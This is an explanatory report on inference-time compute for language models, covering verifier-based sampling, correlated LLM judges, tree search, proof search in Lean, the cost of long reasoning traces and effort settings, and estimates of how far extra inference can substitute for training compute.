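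In Stroebl and colleagues' comparison of four Llama and Code Llama models, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for every model when an error did four times as much harm as a correct answer did good. When errors did little harm, the best number was much higher for the Code Llama models, because their share of wrong acceptances grew slowly with further attempts. Stroebl and colleagues do not say how much harm an error does in any real application, and people wrote the tests used to check the answers. A system that had to write its own tests might do worse, since those tests could also reject correct programs.

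### Judges that make the same mistakes

Where no tests exist, a system can ask language models to judge each answer several times and go with the majority verdict. This reduces errors if the judges' mistakes are independent and each judge is more likely to be right than wrong about the answer. Suppose each judge accepts a certain wrong answer with probability 0.25. The majority of nine independent verdicts accepts it only 5% of the time. But if a wrong answer is so plausible that each judge accepts it with probability 0.75, the majority accepts it 95% of the time.

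Iyengar examined verdicts from eight language-model judges on answers by Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, at least six of the eight judges accepted a third of the 11,015 wrong answers. He then compared one call to a randomly chosen judge with the majority of nine such calls:

| Problem set | Change in acceptance of wrong answers | Change in acceptance of correct answers | Change in final accuracy |
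|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 5% more | 3% more | between −0.3 and +0.1 points |
| GPQA (difficult science questions) | 25% fewer | 7% more | +1.2 points with 4 candidates, +4.8 with 64 |

Extra calls lower the accuracy ceiling when they raise the acceptance rate of wrong answers by a larger factor than that of correct ones. This happened on 61% of the MATH-500 problems. On GPQA, nine calls raised the ceiling on 86% of the problems.

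Judges can still make correlated errors when they are different models. Bay and Yearick cite a measurement of nine judge models whose errors had an average correlation of 0.39. By the standard formula for correlated votes, the nine are equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.39), or about two, independent judges.

Even when extra calls improve the judging, they use up budget that could go to more candidates. Counting each call as one generation, Iyengar found that always making nine calls lowered accuracy by 1.7 points on MATH-500 and 3.8 on GPQA, compared with the best division of the same budget. Always making one call lowered it by 0.1 and 2.6 points, respectively. Filtering can also hurt results when there is only one candidate. For a coding agent on SWE-bench Verified, a human-checked set of GitHub issues, rejecting patches that a model-based verifier scored below 0.5 reduced the share of issues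 solved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the system had nothing to submit in place of the correct patches it rejected.

A selection rule that works on one kind of problem may do badly on another. A score that combined many verifiers chose correct answers for 86–93% of MATH-500 problems, compared with about 81% for the judges. On GPQA, it chose correctly only about 43% of the time, less often than a single judge call. Iyengar recommends measuring the verifier's errors on a small labelled set before deciding how to allocate the budget. In his tests, plans based on these measurements came within 0.8 points of the best choice in hindsight.

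### Spending more on the checking itself

Better checking can recover many of the correct answers that voting misses. Zhao and colleagues had Gemini 1.5 Pro write 200 solutions to each problem and check each solution up to 50 times. In each check, the model first rewrote the solution as a theorem with supporting lemmas and proofs, then looked for errors. If the top solutions had similar scores but different answers, the model compared them in pairs, 100 times per pair. Another version used less compute by having a smaller model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, do the checking.

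| Problem set | At least one correct solution | Majority vote | Checked by Pro | Checked by Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AIME (15 problems) | 11 | 4 | 8 | 7 |
| MATH (500) | 495 | 460 | 467 | 456 |
| LiveBench Math (200) | 164 | 118 | 135 | 119 |
| LiveBench Reasoning (140) | 137 | 75 | 97 | 84 |

On the AIME, careful checking raised the chance of choosing a correct solution, when at least one had been sampled, from 36% to 73%. This result is based on 15 problems, and every score comes from a single run because the method was so expensive. Comparing solutions directly was also important. On MATH, checking each solution separately got 457 problems right, fewer than voting did, and adding comparisons raised this to 467.

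Checking accounted for almost all the cost. Zhao and colleagues estimate that 200 solutions with 50 checks each take about 130 million output tokens, or $650 per question. Their limit on answer length implies that writing the solutions took at most 1.6 million tokens, or about $8. They cut the total to $200 by checking each solution ten times first and dropping the weak ones, and to $12 by using Flash for the checks. But the Flash version clearly beat voting on only two of the four problem sets, and it did worse than voting on MATH.

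Zhao and colleagues also found that, on problems with at least one correct solution among the samples, the system chose correctly more often as the number of samples grew. Their explanation is that a larger pool is more likely to contain a correct solution that is also clearly written and easy to verify. Cobbe and colleagues, by contrast, had seen accuracy fall after 400 samples. A mathematical model in Halder and Pehlevan's *Demystifying LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) allows for both outcomes. Answers in the model are numbers, and the judge scores each by its distance from the judge's own estimate of the truth. More samples keep reducing the error if that estimate is close enough to the truth; otherwise, the error starts to rise beyond a certain number of samples. The more strictly the system favours the top score, the more accurate the judge has to be. Halder and Pehlevan also found a best number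 of samples in small tests with language models on GSM8K.

How a model checks its answers matters, as well as how often. Without special instructions, GPT-4o recognised only 31% of the wrong solutions in a set of difficult cases that Zhao and colleagues collected, while o1-preview, an early reasoning model, recognised 69%. Both models are old, and the set consists of cases left over from the Gemini experiments, so these rates are weak evidence about current models or ordinary errors.

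*One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review* (Nie, Ye and colleagues, 2026) studies research problems where a human expert has to make the final decision. An imperfect verifier can still save the expert a lot of work. In the example with a 29% ceiling, the expert would need to read 50 unfiltered candidates on average to find a correct one, but only about 3.5 that the verifier had accepted.

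Nie and colleagues found that taking more votes from the same judge soon stopped improving the filter. Splitting the work into two steps did better. The first step searches the whole solution and its parts for possible errors, and the second checks whether each one is real and serious. With thresholds that rejected at most 5% of valid solutions, this left experts with an average of 46% fewer invalid solutions than voting did, or 57% fewer after extra training for the second step. The thresholds came from problems with known answers, so a user working on open problems would have to estimate them from similar solved ones.

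The improvement was less reliable when the filter had to keep every valid solution. Under this requirement, the version without extra training, running on the open model gpt-oss-120b, filtered out none of the invalid solutions on a set of university competition problems, the same as voting. The version with extra training filtered out 86% of them.

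## What does tree search add, and at what price?

Tree search scores partial solutions and extends only the promising ones, whereas repeated sampling finishes every answer, even those that went wrong in the first line.

Suppose a solution takes ten steps and the model gets each step right half the time. A complete sample then has a 1 in 1,024 chance of being correct, so finding a correct solution takes about 10,000 steps on average. A system that could always recognise a correct step would need an average of two tries per step, or 20 steps in total.

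Real scorers make mistakes. If the scorer has a 10% chance of discarding the correct line of work at each step, and the system can't go back, that line survives all ten steps only 35% of the time. The value of search therefore depends on how well the system judges unfinished work and whether it can return to a step it abandoned.

### One round of Monte Carlo tree search

Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS) is a method best known from programs that play board games. Each node in the tree is a game position or a partial solution, and each branch is a possible next step. Wu, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Inference Scaling Laws*, describe a version for language models that repeats three stages:

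1. Selection: starting from the root, the system moves to the child node with the highest priority, again and again, until it reaches a node it has not yet expanded.
2. Expansion and evaluation: the language model writes several possible next steps, and a value model scores each one.
3. Backpropagation: the system updates the visit count and average score of every node on the path back to the root.

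The priority of a node is

priority = Q + C × √( ln(N_parent) / N ),

where Q is the node's average score, N is its number of visits, N_parent is its parent's number of visits, and C is a constant. The second term favours nodes with few visits.

Suppose C = 1 and the parent has 12 visits. Step A has an average score of 0.6 after 10 visits, which gives it a priority of 1.10. Step B has an average of 0.4 after 2 visits, which gives it a priority of 1.51. The search tries B, although A has the higher average. If the next two visits to B each score 0.1, B's average falls to 0.25 and its priority to 1.06. A's priority is now 1.11, so the search returns to A.

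Simpler methods keep a fixed number of the best partial solutions after each step, or follow one line of reasoning until it fails and then return to an earlier step.

### What each node costs

Every node needs at least one model call. In game programs, one call to a neural network both suggests moves and estimates who is winning. With language models, one call usually writes the step and another scores it, often with a different model. By the 2N rule, if the scorer only reads,

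FLOP per node ≈ 2 × (generator's parameters) × (tokens written) + 2 × (scorer's parameters) × (tokens read).

The total compute is the compute per node times the number of nodes. Searching a full tree is rarely practical. With five options at each of ten steps, it has over 12 million nodes. Keeping only the best five partial solutions after each step reduces that to 230 nodes.

Search also takes longer than sampling on parallel hardware. A hundred independent samples can run at once, but a search must score the partial solutions at each step before selecting which to extend.

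### Search in place of training: the game of Hex

Jones (2021), in *Scaling Scaling Laws with Board Games*, measured how much search could replace training. He used AlphaZero, in which a neural network learns a game by playing against itself with the help of MCTS, to train agents to play Hex. In Hex, two players take turns placing tokens on a diamond-shaped board, and the first to connect their two sides wins.

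Jones trained about 200 agents on boards from 3×3 to 9×9, always with 64-node searches. He then had some of the 9×9 agents play with 1 to 512 nodes per move. For every tenfold increase in training compute, an agent could play equally well with about a fifteenth of the search compute. With networks of the same size, ten times the training would let an agent play as well with 10 nodes as it had with 150. The saving ends at one node, because the agent has to call its network at least once.

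Jones had expected search to take much less compute than training, so he was surprised that one could replace the other so easily. His explanation is that a search only has to find a good move in one position, while training has to improve play across all positions. A single move does take far less compute than a training run. *Broken Neural Scaling Laws* (2022) reports about 4.12 million FLOP per node for one of his agents, so a 512-node move takes about 2 billion FLOP. Jones capped training on the 9×9 board at 10¹⁷ FLOP, enough for about 50 million such moves.

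Villalobos and Atkinson repeated and extended the experiment and found that the rate depends on how well the agent plays:

| Level of play | Training compute saved | Extra search compute needed |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 10 times | about 40 times |
| High | about 40 times | about 13 times |
| Perfect | none | no trade possible |

Jones's single rate lies between the first two rows. Search becomes more valuable at high skill because larger networks alone stop improving about 500 Elo points below perfect play, and getting past that level requires more search. (In Elo, the chess rating system, a player 500 points behind is expected to score about 5%.) At perfect play, only one combination minimises both training and inference compute, so using more of one no longer saves any of the other.

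Hex suits search unusually well because the program can compute exactly which position follows each move and who has won at the end. A language model working on a mathematics problem usually has no equally reliable way to check its steps.

### Searching over written reasoning

*Tree of Thoughts* (Yao, Yu and colleagues, 2023) applied search to GPT-4's written reasoning. In one task, Game of 24, the player must make 24 from four numbers using basic arithmetic. For 4, 9, 10 and 13, one solution is (10 − 4) × (13 − 9). At each of three steps, GPT-4 proposed operations and rated each result three times as "sure", "maybe" or "impossible". The system kept the five best results and continued from those.

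The test used 100 fairly hard puzzles. A single chain of thought solved 4% of them. With larger budgets, the results were:

| Method | Puzzles solved | Tokens generated per puzzle | Cost per puzzle |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 direct answers, at least one correct | 33% | 1,800 | $0.13 |
| 100 chains of thought, at least one correct | 49% | 6,700 | $0.47 |
| Tree of Thoughts | 74% | 5,500 | $0.74 |

About 60% of the chains of thought had already failed after the first operation, but sampling still used compute to finish them. Search could drop such openings early, and it solved 45% of the puzzles even when it kept only one result per step.

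Tree of Thoughts generated fewer tokens than the 100 chains but cost more, probably in part because every proposal and rating is a separate call with its own prompt. Yao and colleagues list only 1,400 prompt tokens per puzzle, too few to account for the $0.74 cost. Their other results imply rates of about 3 cents per thousand prompt tokens and 6 cents per thousand generated ones, which would put the search at $0.37. A prompt count of 14,000 would explain the $0.74, so the 1,400 may be a misprint.

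Search solved puzzles that 100 chains had missed, at a similar cost per solved puzzle ($1.00, compared with $0.96 for the chains). Search also had a somewhat larger budget, since its $0.74 would have paid for about 157 chains.

Yao and colleagues also tested which parts of the search mattered, using 20 small crosswords. The system filled in one word at a time and backtracked when GPT-4 judged that a remaining clue had become impossible. It got 60% of the words right, compared with 16% for a chain of thought and 20% for the search without backtracking.

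Dropping lines that GPT-4 judged impossible helped on average, and without this step the system got 42% of the words right. But some of those judgments were wrong, as when GPT-4 treated the obsolete word "agend" as a misspelling of "agenda". The version that never dropped a line found the full solution to three puzzles that the normal version missed.

Search added little where one attempt was usually enough. It raised accuracy from 86% to 90% on 100 grade-school math problems from GSM8K, and from 82% to 83% on 100 questions from StrategyQA, where the main difficulty is knowing the facts. Yao and colleagues estimate that their method can need 5 to 100 times as many generated tokens as a chain of thought, which is hard to justify for gains of this size.

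### Search and sampling at equal cost

Wu and colleagues compared search with sampling at equal FLOP, using models with 7 to 34 billion parameters on the MATH and GSM8K problems. They trained a 34-billion-parameter process reward model to guide the search. A process reward model scores individual reasoning steps, while an outcome reward model scores only complete solutions (*Learning Shrinks the Hard Tail*, 2026).

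MCTS did worse than sampling at every budget on MATH. It spent much of its compute on branches that never became complete solutions, which left fewer answers to vote on. Wu and colleagues therefore designed a simpler method called REBASE. It works through the solutions one step at a time and divides a fixed number of continuations, B, among the current partial solutions. Partial solution j, with reward R_j, gets

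W_j = B × exp(R_j / T) / Σ exp(R_k / T),

rounded to a whole number. The sum runs over all current partial solutions, and T controls how strongly the method favours high scores. With B = 32, T = 0.1 (the paper's setting) and rewards of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.6, the three partial solutions get 23, 8 and 1 continuations. Whenever a solution is complete, B falls by one, so the search ends with a full set of answers to vote on.

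This table shows accuracy on 500 MATH problems, with each vote weighted by the reward model's score:

| Model | Independent samples | REBASE | Compute saved by REBASE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 42.8% with 256 | 45.0% with 32 | 6.4 times |
| Llemma-7B | 45.5% with 256 | 46.8% with 32 | 6.8 times |
| Llemma-34B | 46.7% with 64 | 49.2% with 32 | 1.7 times |

The advantage came from the harder problems. On the easiest two of the five difficulty levels, search and sampling did about equally well.

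These savings seem to leave out the reward model's compute. Wu and colleagues list the same FLOP for a plain majority vote as for a weighted vote, though only the weighted vote needs a reward model. By the 2N rule, a 34-billion-parameter model uses about five times as much compute to read a token as a 7-billion-parameter model uses to write one. The ratios in the table still hold because both methods use the reward model, but search has a much smaller advantage over plain voting. If the scorer reads each token once, 32 REBASE solutions from Llemma-7B take as much compute as about 220 unscored samples.

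The saving was smaller for short programs. On the MBPP programming tasks, 8 REBASE solutions from a Llama 3 model did as well as 16 independent samples (pass rates of 69.6% vs. 69.4%). But 32 REBASE solutions did worse than 64 samples (75.8% vs. 79%).

### Searching for formal proofs

Formal proofs suit search better than most tasks do. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, each proof step is a short command called a tactic. Lean runs the tactic and either reports an error or shows what remains to be proved. The search system can save the proof at any point and return to it. A valid step may not lead to a complete proof, so most systems also train a network to estimate how much of the proof remains.

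The tree has to allow for proofs that split into parts. The system needs only one successful tactic to prove a goal, but if that tactic divides the goal into subgoals, the system has to prove all of them.

AlphaProof, a Google DeepMind system with a 3-billion-parameter network, searches this way. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) reports AlphaProof's compute in hours on a TPU, Google's AI chip. Increasing the search from 2 TPU-minutes to 12 TPU-hours per problem, a factor of 360, raised the share of problems solved by just over 10 percentage points on two sets of olympiad and university competition problems.

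AlphaProof's main training phase took about 80,000 TPU-days, as much compute as 160,000 searches of 12 TPU-hours each. Training also reduced the amount of search AlphaProof needed. The final version solved about 30% of past International Mathematical Olympiad problems with only 300 simulations (passes down the tree) per problem. Earlier versions could not reach that level even with vastly more search, so search could not fully replace training for AlphaProof. For the hardest problems, AlphaProof also trains further on variants of the problem, sometimes for hundreds of TPU-days.

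*REAP* (Wang, Ren and colleagues, 2026) reports the compute used by a smaller open system in more detail. The team trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model and tested it on miniF2F, a set of 244 competition-style problems in Lean. They ran 32 separate searches per problem, each with up to 8,192 simulations. The test took about three hours on 32 Nvidia A100 chips and 800 processor cores, or about 24 minutes of A100 time per problem. The system solved 195 of the 244 problems.

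Most of that search budget was unnecessary:

| Maximum simulations per search | Problems solved |
|---|---|
| 512 | 188 (77.0%) |
| 1,024 | 191 (78.3%) |
| 2,048 | 194 (79.5%) |
| 4,096 | 194 (79.5%) |
| 8,192 | 195 (79.9%) |

Raising the limit 16-fold let the model solve seven more problems. Reinforcement learning on proofs the model had found in its own searches helped much more, raising the share solved from 62.3% to 79.9%. This training took 60 A100-days, about as much compute as 15 runs of the full test.

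The estimate of how much proof remained made surprisingly little difference. When Wang and colleagues switched it off, the system still solved 193 problems, though its proofs were slightly longer. The system's success seems to have come mostly from Lean's rejection of invalid steps and the model's choice of tactics.

Training also increased the compute needed for each node. On problems that the model could solve both before and after reinforcement learning, the average tree shrank from 2,368 nodes to 119. But the model had learned to do more with each tactic, and the median time to run one rose from 12 to 43 milliseconds, so the drop in node count overstates the compute saved.

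It is also unclear whether tree search is the best way to find such proofs. Some models write a whole proof at once and try again if Lean rejects it. With 32 attempts per problem, one such model with 4 billion parameters solved 86.1% of miniF2F and another with 8 billion solved 84.6%, both more than the smaller REAP model solved with 32 searches. But what counts as an attempt varies. For REAP it is a search with thousands of simulations, while for the other two models it is one written proof. *FormalML* (2025), a set of Lean problems from machine learning theory, counts each tactic that a search generates as an attempt. Published scores for the same number of attempts therefore don't reliably show which method uses less compute.

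## What do long reasoning traces cost?

A long reasoning trace uses the extra compute on a single answer. It doesn't require multiple samples or a separate scorer, but it can be tens of thousands of tokens long.

### Why writing the steps helps

A language model does roughly the same amount of arithmetic for every token, however hard the question is. It does that arithmetic in a fixed number of stages, because each token passes through the model's layers once, in order. Suppose a calculation has 200 steps, each depending on the one before and taking up one layer. A model with 80 layers can't finish it in the single pass that produces a one-word answer.

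Writing removes this limit. Once the model has written an intermediate result, attention lets every later token use it, starting from the first layer. To multiply 47 by 86, the model can write 47 × 80 = 3,760, then 47 × 6 = 282, and then add them to get 4,042. Each line is easy, given the lines before it. A trace of 10,000 tokens gives the model 10,000 passes, and it can use some of them to check earlier steps or start again with another method.

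### Long traces are slow as well as expensive

Attention makes compute grow faster than length. By the estimate given earlier, and ignoring the prompt, a trace of n tokens takes about

2N × (n + n² / 24d) FLOP,

where d is the model's width. For a width of 10,000, the second term adds 0.4% at 1,000 tokens and 42% at 100,000. Making the trace 100 times longer therefore takes about 141 times as much arithmetic. Cache reading grows even faster, by a factor of 10,000. Models with sparse attention or a compressed cache avoid part of this.

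Long traces also delay the answer. At 50 tokens a second, a hundred samples of 1,000 tokens each take about 20 seconds if they run in parallel. A single trace of 100,000 tokens takes 33 minutes because the model has to write it in sequence. Extra chips can speed up each step only to a limited extent.

Agents alternate between reasoning and using tools, so the waiting adds up over many turns. *Claude Opus 5* (2026), by the AI benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, measured Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 on long office tasks such as writing research reports from thousands of files. At the highest setting, the model averaged 103 turns and 36 minutes per task. Developers now advertise speed alongside accuracy. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores and simulated times for a test of computer use. GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% at about 40 minutes per task, and the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol scored 65.7% at about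 75 minutes.

### How models learned to use long traces

At first, users got reasoning traces by asking for them in the prompt. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model trained through reinforcement learning to reason at length. In this kind of training, the model attempts problems with checkable answers, and software adjusts its weights to make successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write worked solutions. According to OpenAI, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into easier ones and change its approach when it got stuck.

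Answers can also grow longer during training without anyone asking for it. Slides from Stanford's reinforcement learning course CS224R (2026) show that accuracy and response length rose together while DeepSeek trained its R1-Zero model. Responses probably grew longer because longer attempts succeeded more often, so the training reinforced them.

On the 2024 AIME mathematics competition, OpenAI's previous model GPT-4o solved 12% of the problems and o1 solved 74%, with one answer per problem. Sampling more answers on top of the long traces raised o1's score further, to 83% with a vote among 64 answers and to 93% with a trained scorer choosing from 1,000. o1's gain over GPT-4o was much smaller on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, where GPT-4o scored 88.0% and o1 scored 90.8%.

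Most of the improvement in early reasoning models seems to have come from longer traces. In *How Well Does RL Scale?* (2025), Oxford researcher Toby Ord compared Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 3.6 with Sonnet 3.7, the reasoning model probably built from it. With traces of equal length, Sonnet 3.7 did only slightly better. Most of its advantage came from its ability to make good use of traces about 30 times longer. Ord estimates that reinforcement learning added only about 1% to the training cost of such models, while running them at their advertised level of performance cost about 30 times as much per answer.

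### One model at five settings

Users can now choose how much a model reasons. OpenAI and Anthropic both offer five effort settings on their leading models: low, medium, high, xhigh and max. Anthropic's *Effort*, a guide for developers, describes the setting as a signal to the model, not a strict token budget. The setting affects all the text the model produces, including its tool calls. According to Anthropic's *Steering thinking*, Claude skips reasoning on simple tasks at low effort.

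The next table comes from Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra*, which covers a model that OpenAI released in September 2026 and has since replaced. The score is an index that combines tests of office work, coding, science and general knowledge.

| Effort | Score | Output tokens for the whole index | Minutes per task | Seconds before the answer starts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 43 | 10.3 million | 3.1 | 3 |
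| Medium | 52 | 18.2 million | 6.6 | 6 |
| High | 55 | 25.6 million | 8.0 | 37 |
| Xhigh | 55 | 32.3 million | 9.4 | 97 |
| Max | 57 | 54.3 million | 19.2 | 200 |

Going from low to medium effort added 9 points and used 77% more tokens. Going from high to max added 2 points, used 112% more tokens, and made users wait more than five times as long for the answer to start. Artificial Analysis calculates minutes per task by dividing output tokens by writing speed, so this figure excludes time spent waiting for tools.

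Artificial Analysis' *GPT-6 Astra ties leadership with Claude Fable 5.1* (2026) reports a cost of $0.82 per task at low effort and $3.26 at max effort, on an earlier version of the index. At $50 per million, the average of 27,000 output tokens per task costs $1.35, less than half of the higher figure. The rest must have gone mainly on input, because an agent's earlier text is charged as input again at every turn, though at a discount when the provider has cached it.

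Other models show the same pattern of diminishing returns. On a still older version of the index, Artificial Analysis (2026) found that Claude Fable 5.1, an Anthropic model, scored 58 at low effort and 66 at max effort, where it used 11 times as many output tokens. Going from xhigh to max added the last of those points and raised the cost per task from $2.72 to $3.76. On the office tasks, Claude Opus 5 gained 87 Elo points between high and xhigh effort for an extra $3.85 per task, then only 27 points between xhigh and max for another $3.53. On the usual Elo scale, a 27-point lead means winning about 54% of comparisons.

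A higher effort setting can also make a whole task cheaper. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports tests of the model on simple games whose rules players have to discover. With ARC Prize's standard software, GPT-6 Astra scored 38.6% at medium effort for a total cost of $48,090, and 62.7% at max effort for $26,098. A model that works out the rules early probably needs fewer moves, and every move requires another paid call. More reasoning didn't always raise the score, though, as the model scored 35.2% with reasoning switched off, twice its score at low effort.

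### Ord's comparison of training with inference

Ord argues that spending more on reinforcement learning, to get better answers of the same length, is a poor way to avoid the expense of longer traces. His evidence begins with two charts that OpenAI published with o1. Both plot AIME accuracy against compute on a logarithmic scale, one for the compute used in reinforcement learning and the other for the compute used at inference. The points in each chart lie close to a straight line, so Ord could compare the slopes. He then checked the training slope against a chart for a different version of the AIME, from the launch of o1's successor, o3.

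| Compute that increased | Increase | AIME accuracy | Gain per tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inference (o1) | 100 times | about 20% to 80% | 30 points |
| Reinforcement learning (o1) | 100 times | about 33% to 66% | 16.5 points |
| Reinforcement learning (o1, then o3) | 10,000 times | about 26% to 88% | 15.5 points |

The training slope is about half the inference slope, so the same gain takes about twice as many orders of magnitude of compute when it comes from training. To go from 20% to 80%, a developer needs 100 times as much inference or about 10,000 times as much reinforcement learning. The 10,000 figure is approximate, since a slope of exactly 16.5 points per tenfold increase in training would put it at about 4,300.

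The rule also predicts that ten times as much reinforcement learning has the same effect as using about three times as many tokens (the square root of ten is 3.2). Ord found that o3, with about ten times as much of this training as o1, needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on tests of coding and science. The GPT-5 comparison is weaker evidence because Ord infers the tenfold increase in its training from the pattern he is trying to confirm.

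Even at this exchange rate, scaling up reinforcement learning was well worth the compute at first because developers had used so little of it. If it takes 1% as much compute as pre-training, the initial training on large amounts of text, raising that to 10% increases total training compute by only about 9%, and every answer can then be a third as long. But if reinforcement learning already takes as much compute as pre-training, another tenfold increase multiplies the total by 5.5. A chart from Elon Musk's xAI suggested that its Grok 4 model had reached equal compute for the two in July 2025, and Ord thought that the other leading developers were not far behind.

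Ord concludes that reinforcement learning improves performance largely by letting models use longer traces, and that further progress from this approach will need many more tokens per answer. He thinks the extra tokens give a model more time to work on a problem without making it more intelligent.

Neither training curve isolates the effect of reinforcement learning at a fixed answer length. R1-Zero's answers grew longer during training, and if o1's did too, part of the gain in OpenAI's training chart came from extra inference. In that case, training alone would contribute even less than Ord estimates. His comparisons of o1, o3 and GPT-5 at different token counts avoid this problem, but those models may differ in more than the amount of reinforcement learning.

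### Epoch AI's reply

Epoch AI's *How persistent is the inference cost burden?* (2026) accepts much of this. It agrees that extra inference often seems more efficient than extra reinforcement learning on tasks a model can solve by reasoning longer. It adds that Ord may underrate inference, since he mostly leaves out methods such as choosing the best of many samples. However, it questions the figure of 10,000 and how long the cost will last.

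OpenAI removed the numbers from the compute axes of the o1 charts, but *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, a November 2025 version of Ord's essay, reproduces a copy in which OpenAI labelled the relative amounts of compute. Both axes do span a factor of about 100. However, each line is based on only a few points, and outsiders don't know the details of OpenAI's training that could have affected the slope.

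A better algorithm could also make the training curve steeper. Epoch cites an experiment in which a newer method of reinforcement learning had more than twice the slope of GRPO, a widely used method. If o1's training slope doubled, 100 times as much training would improve performance about as much as 100 times as much inference. The experiment used far less compute than o1 or o3, so it shows only that the slope can vary. Epoch also points out that OpenAI had little reason to make reinforcement learning efficient while it was a small part of the budget, and has probably improved it since.

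More reinforcement learning also lets models complete tasks that they couldn't do before with any amount of inference. Epoch cites many of the software tasks that METR, a research organisation, uses to measure how long a piece of work AI systems can finish. But Epoch agrees with Ord that models complete these tasks largely by writing more, partly because the work itself has more steps. Reinforcement learning doesn't seem to fit more of those steps into each pass through the model.

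Both sides therefore expect new abilities to require long, expensive traces at first. They disagree about how fast the cost will drop, and Epoch expects the price of any given level of performance to keep falling quickly.

### When a trace is longer than useful

More reasoning sometimes makes the result worse. Claude Opus 5 scored lower at max effort than at a lower setting on two coding benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic claims its new Claude Opus 5 delivers near Fable 5 performance*. Cheng-Yuan Lee, who develops the FrontierCode benchmark, said such a drop is expected because the grading also checks whether a model changes only the code it has to. At higher effort, Opus 5 tends to rewrite the surrounding code when a small fix would do. The lower score therefore reflects unnecessary changes, which may or may not introduce more bugs.

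Extra reasoning often doesn't improve the score. GPT-6 Astra's index score was the same at high and xhigh effort, although xhigh used 26% more tokens and took 60 seconds longer to start its answer. In a second test setup for the ARC-AGI-3 games, which let the model keep its earlier reasoning between moves, it scored 99.9% at high effort and 98.6% at max, a difference small enough to be chance.

Anthropic recommends starting its Claude Fable 5.2 model at high effort, which already gives most of the gain, and going higher only when the user has measured an improvement. It suggests keeping max for rare tasks where time and tokens don't matter, since the gain over xhigh is often small. The best setting depends on the task, and a user can find it only by running the same task at several settings, which takes more compute.

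### Training models to reason briefly

Ordinary reinforcement learning does not reward a model for stopping early, because a correct answer earns the same reward after 1,000 tokens as after 50,000. A developer can discourage long reasoning by subtracting a small penalty for each token. If a correct answer earns 1 and the penalty is 0.00001 per token, another 10,000 tokens reduce the reward by 0.1. They then increase the expected reward only if they raise the chance of a correct answer by more than 10 percentage points. If the penalty is too high, the model stops too early on hard problems that it could have solved.

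Recent models reach the same results as earlier ones with much shorter traces. According to Epoch AI, Anthropic made Claude's reasoning substantially less wordy between Sonnet 3.7 and Sonnet 4. On FrontierMath, a set of very difficult math problems, OpenAI's o4-mini needed about 43 million output tokens to solve roughly 27% in April 2025. In December 2025, GPT-5.2 reached the same score at low effort with about 5 million. *Claude Does More With Fewer Tokens* reports that, in Anthropic's own tests, Claude Opus 4.5 at medium effort matched the earlier Sonnet 4.5 on SWE-bench Verified with 76% fewer output tokens.

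When each token costs more, the total cost falls by less than the number of tokens does. The FrontierMath traces became almost nine times shorter, but the cost fell only about threefold. GPT-6 Astra used a third as many tokens per coding task as GPT-5.6 Sol, at 2.5 times the price per token, and cost about 15% more per task for a higher score. Some of the saving in length may come from larger models that do more in each pass, which would shift part of the cost from the length of the trace to the size of the model. Epoch notes that models are rapidly getting better at reasoning within a single pass, and that this doesn't seem to come from reinforcement learning.

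Brevity may also reduce quality. On a set of realistic tasks from 44 occupations, GPT-6 Astra took 24 turns per task, compared with 45 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and scored about 45 Elo points lower. Artificial Analysis reports both differences but doesn't establish that taking fewer turns caused the lower score.

Some traces are long only because the software around the model throws away earlier reasoning, so the model has to work out the same things again. OpenAI's *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned less before each move and roughly tripled its score after the software was set to keep that reasoning between moves and condense the conversation when it got too long. ARC Prize also found that GPT-6 Astra used 49% fewer tokens with these settings on games it solved both with and without them.

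## How much training compute can extra inference replace?

Ord compared inference with reinforcement learning, one stage of training. Other researchers have compared it with training as a whole, by asking how much more inference a less-trained model needs to match a better-trained one. The resulting exchange rate between training and inference holds only over a limited range, beyond which no realistic amount of inference makes up for further cuts in training.

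Researchers usually give training and inference compute in orders of magnitude. If cutting training compute by one order of magnitude requires 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute, a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 32 times the inference compute to perform as well, and a model trained with a hundredth needs 1,000 times.

### Curves of equal performance

Many combinations of training and inference can produce the same score on a test. Plotted with training compute on one axis and inference compute on the other, they form a curve of equal performance. These invented figures show the typical shape:

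| Training compute (FLOP) | Inference compute per question (FLOP) |
|---|---|
| 10²⁶ | 5 × 10¹³ |
| 10²⁵ | 10¹⁴ |
| 10²⁴ | 3 × 10¹⁵ |
| 3 × 10²³ | 3 × 10¹⁸ |
| 10²³ | no amount is enough |

Cutting training compute from 10²⁵ to 10²⁴ FLOP requires 1.5 orders of magnitude more inference compute to maintain the same performance. Cutting training by another half order of magnitude requires three more orders of magnitude of inference, a ratio of 6 to 1. At the high-training end of the curve, ten times more training only halves the inference needed, because the model still has to run at least once per question. On logarithmic axes, the curve looks like a rounded L.

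Villalobos and Atkinson define the span as the part of the curve where the marginal rate is better than 6 to 1. In the example, the span ends at 3 × 10²³ FLOP.

### Estimates for each technique

Villalobos and Atkinson fitted curves like this to published results for several techniques. The spans below are in orders of magnitude.

| Technique | Training span | Inference span | Effect of larger scale | Where models stood in 2023 |
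|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smaller model, more training text | 1.2 | 0.7 | none | least training |
| Monte Carlo tree search (Hex) | 1.6 | 1.6 | span vanishes near perfect play | mixed |
| Pruning (removing unimportant weights and retraining) | about 1 | about 1 | span grows slightly | least training |
| Repeated sampling, cheap checking | 3 | 6 | span grows | least inference |
| Repeated sampling, expensive checking | 1 | 1.45 | none | least inference |
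| Chain of thought | not measured | not measured | unknown | least inference |

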